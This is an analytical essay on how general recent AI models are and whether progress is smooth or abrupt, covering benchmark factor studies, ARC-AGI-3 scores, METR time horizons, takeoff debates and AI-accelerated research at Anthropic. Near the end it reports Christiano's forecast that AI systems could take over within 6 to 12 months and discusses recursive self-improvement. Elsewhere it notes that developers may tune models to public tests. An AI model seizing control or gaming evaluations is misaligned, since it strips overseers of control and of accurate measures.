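People still chose the problems. The Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov, quoted by Nakanune.ru, said that AI systems were solving questions humans had already posed, and that nobody yet knew whether they could pose new ones. Hassabis had made the same distinction in February, when he told a conference in New Delhi that finding the right question is much harder than proving a conjecture (Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*).

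The outcome of the bet between Ngo and Yudkowsky depends on whether the models of 2026 count as general intelligences. If they don't, Ngo was right that narrow systems would pass most people at research, and Yudkowsky's guess that they would stall below the least able people was badly wrong. If they do, Yudkowsky's guess has not been refuted, but he was too pessimistic about how soon the GPT line of models would become general. Yudkowsky was right that fluency and science are different abilities. ChatGPT made conversation with a machine commonplace in 2022, about four years before the major proofs of 2026.

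### One factor behind the scores

Researchers have looked for a counterpart of *g*, the general factor in human test scores, by treating each AI model like a person taking a battery of tests. If a single number for each model reproduced all its scores exactly, one factor would explain 100 per cent of the variation.

In every recent study, a single factor explains more of the variation in AI models' test scores than the 40 to 60 per cent usual for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 per cent for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79 per cent on twelve tests, four of which imitate paid work such as customer service for a bank.

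Much of this arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, in a school with pupils from five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both depend on age. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu found that a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it lowered that factor's share of what the tests have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but with only 96 sets of scores, the uncertainty was large enough that the true drop could be zero. Model size has a similar effect. Zhu reports that Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after allowing for size.

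A strong factor remains after these corrections. It would appear if all the tests drew on a common core, but it could also appear without one. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed this out in 1916. Suppose a model has a great many small, independent skills of equal importance, and each test draws on a random fraction *p* of them. Two tests then share *p*² of the skills, and the correlation between them is

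*p*² / *p* = *p*

The average correlation between tests in Zhu's data is 0.79. A large set of unrelated skills would produce this correlation if each test used about 79 per cent of them. With that much overlap, a developer might not care whether the correlation comes from one core ability or from thousands of small skills that nearly every task needs.

Companies also train their models on many domains at once. A company with a bigger budget can buy better training material for law, medicine and programming in the same year, so its models may improve in all three even if the abilities have nothing in common. Companies have a commercial reason to combine these abilities in one product. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said this year that the company had pulled back from Sora, its video generator, because keeping up two separate lines of technology is hard when computing power is scarce (R&D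 World). Abilities may therefore arrive together in a model because the company planned them together.

If a single ability explained performance in every domain, the factor should not weaken when training methods change, but Krakauer found that it did. It explained 92 per cent of the variation on four tests among models from March 2023 to March 2024, when all the companies were mainly building bigger networks. Among models that came after reasoning training arrived, it explained 64 per cent. A second factor seemed to separate "depth of search", the strength of reasoning models, from "breadth of recall". But the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer warns that this is too few to settle the question.

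In a more demanding test, Zhu predicted a model's score on one kind of paid work from its scores on all the other tests. A simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81 per cent. This small gain reversed with a different family of prediction methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, similarly found that one number per model predicts most scores well. They cite an analysis by the researcher Burnham, who needed a second number for "Claudiness", the strong programming but weak vision and mathematics common in Claude models of that time. Claude's later proofs suggest that such a profile can be a temporary stage in a company's training programme.

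Developers also know the public tests and optimise for them. In October 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index around secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and the scores of Chinese open models immediately fell by tens of per cent (Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*). Some of their apparent breadth evidently came from familiarity with the old tasks, though the new ones may also have happened to suit the expensive American models.

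### Strong at proofs, weak at simple games

A high correlation between scores in different domains means that models better at one thing tend to be better at others, but it doesn't measure how each ability compares with a person's. Scores for algebra and tying shoelaces could rise together perfectly even if every model were excellent at algebra and very poor at tying shoelaces. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Hassabis described the AI of February 2026 as "jagged intelligences" that could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary mathematics when questions were phrased in a certain way.

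The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026 to test Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. The player gets no instructions and has to find out the rules and the goal by trying things. People with no preparation solved all 135 games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which depends on *h*, the number of actions that the second-best of ten first-time players needed for a level, and *a*, the number the AI used:

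score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score in the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% |

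GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture when it scored 7.8 per cent on games that untrained people find easy. The conjecture, an old problem that had defeated specialists, is about covering a network with loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. Success at the games followed within months, so these abilities arrived close together, but in an order that nobody would expect of a human.

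OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the model's failure to the way the test ran it. The test did not keep the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next, so the model had to work from its notes. With that reasoning preserved and long histories condensed, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first. The same difference appears in later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100 per cent with its reasoning preserved and 70.3 per cent without, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

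A low score can therefore come from the setup around a model as well as from a missing ability, just as people do long division badly without paper. But ARC Prize has a reason to keep the standard test, since people who build support for a model can hide its lack of generality by supplying their own. In an early experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built support program and scored 97.1 per cent on a game the program's builders knew and 0 per cent on one they did not.

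Mastering the ARC-AGI-3 games doesn't settle the question either. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), but the ARC Prize Foundation cautions that this doesn't prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds (ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*). Narrow systems can also make some progress on such tests. On the older ARC-AGI-2, which asks for the rule behind a few coloured grids, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent. The previous year's winning entry scored 24.03 per cent, but on a different set of puzzles.

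The newest models are still uneven across domains. ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも* compares Google's Gemini 4 Argon with GPT-6 Astra in October. Gemini scored 84.2 per cent to Astra's 71.8 on a test of following long documents, but 55.0 to Astra's 65.5 on software engineering. A new version of a model can also improve in some ways and get worse in others. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways.

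In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI systems' abilities to be uneven across domains. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that no scale can order it from less to more without arbitrary choices. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI scores 98 in mathematics and 5 in games, and a person scores 10 and 95. If the two domains count equally, the person has the higher average, 52.5 to 51.5. If mathematics counts for 60 per cent, the AI has the higher average, 60.8 to 44.

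They conclude that neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant result on one kind of test shows whether a system has general intelligence. This seems right, and it applies to the Riemann proof as much as to the early ARC scores. But the factor studies found that models that lead on one test usually lead on the others, so most weightings would rank AI systems in roughly the same order. The choice of weights matters far more when comparing an AI with a human, because their strengths differ.

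Robots show another kind of unevenness, because they can learn about the physical world without learning new ways to act in it. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2, a robot controller trained on text and pictures from the web as well as demonstrations by robots. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for a predecessor that had relied on the robot data. When its developers asked for something to use as an improvised hammer, it picked up a rock. They also reported that the web material had taught it no new movements, so it could not have learned from a book how to strike a flake from a stone. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could clean kitchens in homes that were not in their training data, after learning from many kinds of robots and many homes. That breadth came largely from broader experience, as Hanson would have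 expected.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

Correlations among commercial models cannot separate shared mental operations from shared budgets. An experiment can, by training a model on one subject and testing it on another. One way to express the result is as a ratio:

transfer = gain in B after training on A / gain in B after the same amount of training on B

Red and blue cars would score close to 1. If reactor physics and surgery share only a little, they would score close to 0.

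In 2025 Tian Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 5,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Its score on one set of competition mathematics problems more than doubled, and its score on an easier set rose by 38 per cent. The same year Yunfei Xie and colleagues trained an image-reading model to play simple arcade games such as Snake, with no equations or worked solutions in that training, and it also became better at mathematical questions with diagrams.

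These results are much more encouraging for a common core than the memory-training studies in people, where practice barely transferred to other tasks. But the models had already read a great deal of mathematics before they saw a puzzle. The puzzles may have taught them no new mathematics, only to check their work and try again, which would help in any subject they had already studied. That is still a general skill, but it is closer to good study habits than to an ability to make sense of an unfamiliar field. Neither team measured transfer to a subject missing from the earlier training.

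The ARC games offer some evidence of deeper transfer. GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. Claude Opus 5 wrote out one kind of puzzle in algebra and produced equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. Physicists similarly used mathematics learned elsewhere to make a new problem easier when they described neutrons with equations resembling those for heat.

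Opus 5 also provides evidence on the other side. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic built the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it improved far less over the previous model, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but Opus 4.8 beat it on a game that combined its rules more unusually. Ning thought that training on typical games of the genre would produce this pattern, though the test cannot show what data Anthropic used. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks often fail outside the kinds of things they trained on.

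Hassabis has proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought the systems of February 2026 clearly could not. An equivalent test for reactors would use a model trained on nothing written after December 1938. Given Hahn's finding that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces barium, the model might work out fission and the need for a moderator, as Meitner, Frisch and Fermi's group did. It could not work out by reasoning alone what share of neutrons fission releases after a delay, so a fair version of the test would let the model request experiments and give it the results.

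### What AI does for reactors

Nuclear engineering is a poor test of whether today's models can enter a novel domain, because they were trained on its textbooks. It is a better test of whether they can do a job they can already describe.

AI has been useful in design for some time. In 2020 Majdi Radaideh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, to arrange the rods in a nuclear fuel assembly. The problem resembles a board game in which the pieces are rods of different enrichment and a physics simulation scores each layout. The researchers estimated that better layouts could make the rods last about 5 per cent longer. Their system was narrow, like AlphaZero after it had learned a single game, and it relied on a simulator that people had built from decades of measurements.

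The nuclear industry began using language models for paperwork. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool to draft the engineering and safety reports required for a construction permit or operating licence. Engineers review and correct the drafts, and the regulator still decides whether to approve the application. The same month, Westinghouse and Google described a trial in which AI produced and improved a work plan for assembling part of an AP1000, the reactor design whose construction at Vogtle ran far behind schedule. Such a plan lists crews' tasks in order, but the crews still have to pour the concrete and weld the pipes.

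This division follows from how the models learn. Safety reports, codes and calculations exist as text, and a computer can check some of them quickly. Construction depends more on practical knowledge, and the industry has written down less of that. Even the models' mathematics is of limited use to reactor engineers. OpenAI's models produced a proof this year about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but engineers had long used computers to approximate solutions to those equations for the water in a reactor core and checked the answers against experiments.

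Scientists report a similar shift in their own work. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent had a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25 per cent had a smaller one. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. Testing is particularly slow for reactor designers, because a new fuel may have to spend years in a test reactor before a regulator accepts it.

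How much AI shortens a project depends on how much of the work it can speed up. Suppose a nuclear plant takes ten years, three for design and documents and seven for building and testing. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the plant would take 0.3 + 7 = 7.3 years, and even if that part took no time, the plant would still take seven. This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that the stages do not affect each other. Builders at Vogtle lost time partly because they started with unfinished designs, so better drawings might shorten the seven years as well.

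## How gradual improvement can produce a sharp change in what can be done

A tool that drafts safety reports for a nuclear plant is useful even if it makes a mistake on every tenth page, because engineers correct the drafts. An AI system that completed a whole design alone would have to be far more reliable, since one early mistake could spoil all the work that depends on it. A system can improve steadily for years without being able to do long jobs like this, and then become able to do them quite quickly.

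### A thousand steps in a row

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, all of which must succeed, and a system succeeds at each step with the same probability *p*, regardless of what happened at the others. It completes the task with probability *p*^1000. The system has a 50% chance of completing a task with *n* = ln 2 / (−ln *p*) steps.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Steps completed with even odds |
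|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |

An observer who tested single steps would hardly notice the difference between 99 and 99.9 per cent reliability. An observer who tested only the whole task would see the system go from almost always failing to succeeding more than a third of the time. The last column grows tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold, with no jump at any point. The sharp change comes from fixing the length of the task at 1,000 steps. On a task of 100 steps, the system with 99 per cent reliability already succeeds 37 per cent of the time.

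The length of task a system is useful for also depends on how much failure the user can tolerate. A system that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time has a 50 per cent chance of completing 693 steps without error, an 80 per cent chance of completing 223, and a 99 per cent chance of completing 10. A programmer who can run the code and try again will therefore find the system useful long before a reactor designer does.

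### Checking, repairing and getting stuck

People who do long jobs check their work. Suppose a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a checker catches 90 per cent of its errors so that it can redo those steps. The system then performs almost as well as one that is 99.9 per cent reliable, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004 per cent to 36 per cent. If the checker catches 99 per cent of errors, the chance is 90 per cent. The system has to redo only about one step in a hundred. It could therefore become able to complete much longer projects by getting better at spotting mistakes, which is close to what Byrnes calls discernment, without getting any better at the steps themselves.

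A system can also attempt each step three times and take the majority answer. If each attempt is wrong with probability *e*, the majority is wrong with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³. At *e* = 1 per cent this is 0.03 per cent, and the system completes 1,000 steps 74 per cent of the time. At *e* = 60 per cent the majority is wrong 65 per cent of the time. The threshold is exactly *e* = 50 per cent, and voting reduces errors below it and adds to them above it. The method also requires the three attempts to fail independently, and three copies of one model may well make the same mistakes.

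Repairs have a threshold too, because a repair can introduce new faults. If a design starts with ten faults and each repair causes *m* new ones on average, the engineers will make an average of 10 / (1 − *m*) repairs. That is 20 repairs when *m* is 0.5, 100 when it is 0.9, and 1,000 when it is 0.99. When *m* reaches 1, the average becomes infinite. Neutrons in a pile that cannot quite sustain a chain reaction multiply by the same formula, with *k* in place of *m*.

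Real projects also differ from the chain of steps in that their failures are not independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt were a coin toss, GPT-5 would succeed on all six in only about one task in 64.

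Trying again therefore helps with careless slips but not with missing knowledge. The operators at Hanford could not have kept their reactor running by repeating the start-up more carefully, because they did not know about xenon. The share of projects that succeed also depends on whether failures are bunched together. If 1 per cent of steps fail and the failures are scattered at random, about four projects in 100,000 succeed. If all the failures fall in one project out of every hundred, 99 per cent of projects succeed. The success rate on single steps is therefore not enough to show whether a system can complete a large project.

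### How long a task AI can complete

METR measures something like the last column of the table. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then calculated the length of task at which each AI model succeeds half the time, which they called the model's time horizon. It reflects how long a task takes people, not how long the AI works on it. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

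The horizon then grew faster than some forecasters expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leader at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about twelve hours.

If we treat each minute of human work as one step, o3 was roughly 99.4 per cent reliable per minute and Opus 4.6 was roughly 99.9 per cent reliable. On a task of 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, the chance of success would rise from 0.2 to 38 per cent, even without a jump on METR's chart.

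By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its set had few tasks that long. In January METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and had relied on estimates for the rest. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent whatever assumptions were used. But counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent, so the trend is better established than any single model's figure.

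On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

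Companies' records of their own work show a bigger gap. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared projections based on METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the projected task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Employees' choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, since few would give an AI a month's work to see whether it fails. But METR had earlier found that its agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it, and real projects require more than passing an automatic test.

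### Jumps made by the choice of metric

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must give a five-digit sum and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores 3 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it scores 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 77 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose smoothly instead of suddenly. They also deliberately produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing harsh metrics.

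The digits here play the same role as the steps in the chain. Whether the jumps are real depends on what the answer is for, though the finding is often taken to mean that they were illusions. A reactor designer who needs the amount of cadmium in a control rod can't use a figure with four correct digits and a wrong first one. For that designer, a metric that gives no partial credit is the right one, and the jump is real. Partial credit is more useful for prediction, because it produces a smooth curve that people can use to estimate when useful answers will come.

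Time horizons can distort progress in a similar way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises at a steady rate with the time it takes people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult for the models. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model improved steadily, its horizon would seem to rise suddenly in the first range.

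### Christiano and Grace against Yudkowsky

These examples show that smooth improvement can have abrupt effects. People who study AI risk have argued for years about whether the improvement itself will be smooth. On one side are Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts notes in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that both set out their reasons at about the same time. Christiano's appeared in *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay that revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

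AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. Single technological advances worth more than ten years seem to be rare, and the group had verified only about five. It excluded cases that start from zero, such as the number of scooters before the first was built, because any increase from zero is infinite in proportion.

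Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The name often given to this, slow takeoff, is misleading because doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year. He expected gradual progress because he thought developers who want a very useful AI will first build a slightly less useful one, which people will put to work.

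Christiano explained the human leap, an apparent counterexample to gradual improvement, by arguing that natural selection was not optimising chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Their success depended mostly on other things, so simple changes that would have made them much better at all three may well have existed without ever being favoured by selection. AI developers do try to make their systems useful and would look for such changes from the start. AI Impacts adds that selection for human-like success could probably have produced creatures with smaller brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. It also doubts that the leap came mainly from individual intelligence, since language and other ways of sharing innovations made groups more capable.

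Yudkowsky replied in September 2021 with the argument from stone tools to nuclear plants. Natural selection would never have trained one animal separately in nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and the behaviour of heat, but a brain selected for Stone Age tasks turned out to be general enough for all of them. He concluded that there are places in the space of possible minds where you "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". Whether such places exist doesn't depend on what natural selection favoured, and AI developers could run into one too.

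He also thought Christiano was arguing from ignorance. If evolution and AI development differ, the human case may be a poor guide to AI, but this does not show that AI progress will be smooth. That is logically correct. The argument then depends on the general record of technology, which favours Grace, and on whether intelligence resembles other technologies, which is the point in dispute. The record may also be less relevant than it looks. Suppose cultural accumulation began when human ancestors could first pass on more than they lost, as in Henrich's equation with its minimum number of learners. The human leap was then a start from zero, and AI Impacts did not count such starts.

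Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides Christiano's answer into two claims. The first is that simple changes to chimpanzees would have helped them greatly, and the second is that AI developers will keep making whatever changes help most. Recent history counts partly against the second claim. Reasoning training made DeepSeek's model far better at mathematics without a bigger network. Developers had missed this simple and powerful technique for a while, even though many well-funded companies were looking for such gains. But it spread through the industry within months, so it did not give one company the large lead that Yudkowsky feared such a discovery might.

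Yudkowsky's other reply was that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology may have almost none of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no currency had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Fermi's pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but a chain reaction dies out at a *k* of 0.999 and grows at a *k* of 1.001.

CP-1 supports both sides of this argument. The threshold at *k* = 1 was sharp, but delayed neutrons kept the pile's power growing slowly after it was crossed. The first Hanford reactor started nearly two years later, after an enormous building programme, and the first nuclear power station did not start until 1954. Fermi's group knew the theory and what to measure, so they could use the smooth fall of *R*²/*A* to predict when the pile would reach the threshold, but nobody has an equivalent measure for general intelligence.

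Yudkowsky also expected laws and bureaucracy to limit AI's economic effects until a system was powerful enough to get around them, so he predicted that growth would look normal until very late. Normal growth now is therefore compatible with both views.

### A faster slope at Anthropic

The best evidence about whether AI progress is changing pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study of internal data at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. METR estimated that the company's scores on a combined index of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about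 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, but considered this share very uncertain.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reasons for caution. With other sources of error included, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed up progress further. Employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these informal polls little weight. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

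Whether the data show a step or a steeper slope depends on which models the chart includes. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress at the old pace before and after it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) With the unreleased models included, the chart shows a sustained acceleration. By AI Impacts' yardstick of ten years of progress in a single advance, this is a small change, because Anthropic gained about one extra year of progress over the course of a year.

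A smooth acceleration can lead to an abrupt outcome if it feeds on itself. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research after 12 months, and each further doubling takes the same amount of research as the first. The next doublings then take 6 months, 3 months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into two years. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, every one takes 12 months. If each takes three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. A moderate difference in how quickly the remaining problems get harder can therefore determine whether progress explodes or climbs steadily, and the threshold is a factor of two.

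Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. No one outside the companies can say what the factor is. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the study and was not confident. Limits on computing power and the time experiments take might slow AI progress, as delayed neutrons slowed the growth of the chain reaction in CP-1.

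Christiano himself now expects very rapid progress. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls forecasts of such disasters within months outliers, even among people who worry about AI takeover. His forecast does not contradict his old essay, because progress can be continuous and still be very fast. Gradual progress therefore may not take decades, as some people had hoped it would.

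### Scales of generality

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that grades AI systems by performance and generality. Performance runs from no AI to superhuman, with the levels between defined largely by comparison with skilled adults. A "competent" system does as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one as well as the top tenth. Generality has only two values, narrow and general. A system is general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. On this grid AlphaFold is narrow and superhuman, while the chatbots of 2023 were general but only one level above no AI.

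Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) rated AI agents on autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of their goals, and generality. Their generality scale has five levels, from a single specialised task to roughly the full range of human cognitive work. A system that went from playing one game to playing many, or from programming to all office work, would move up this scale but might stay in the same half of Morris and colleagues' grid.

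The number of levels on a scale of generality affects how sudden progress looks. If a system gains five new domains a year, out of a hundred, then on a two-level scale it stays narrow for years and becomes general on the day its assessors decide that its range is wide. On a five-level scale it makes several smaller jumps, and on a continuous measure such as Chollet's it might make none. The two-level scale is easier for a company or a regulator to use because it needs only one line, but a headline announcing that a system has crossed that line gives little information about how much the system changed that week.

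Morris and colleagues were right to separate generality from performance. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes the first large language models as general though barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues on this basis that AGI arrived with language models, because predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world. OpenAI, by contrast, said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra in September 2026. The two claims place the threshold for AGI at different combinations of generality and performance. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point", but it matters in practice because at that level an employer can hand over a whole job.

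### What a forecaster should expect

If the next jump is an artifact of measurement, it should disappear when researchers score the same answers with partial credit or plot the same models on another scale. This check takes little work, and a good time to run it is when a company announces a jump.

Forecasters can instead predict thresholds in consequences by following a smooth measure, such as reliability per step, and working out when it will be high enough for a particular job. In the chain model, an even chance of completing a job requires 99.3 per cent reliability per step for 100 steps, 99.93 per cent for 1,000 steps and 99.99993 per cent for a million. AI's ability to do each job changes abruptly, but at different times for different jobs, so the economy as a whole may change fairly smoothly. It would change suddenly if many jobs needed about the same reliability, or if AI research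 were one of the first jobs AI could do.

A threshold in mechanism is the hardest kind to forecast, because a trend measured under the old mechanism may not predict progress under the new one. The change might be small at first, as it was in the pile at Chicago, and its early sign would be skill in a subject nobody had trained the system in. Forecasters who take this possibility seriously should therefore allow for large changes within months, even while METR's trend holds steady. They would learn more from experiments on transfer between subjects than from another point on the chart.
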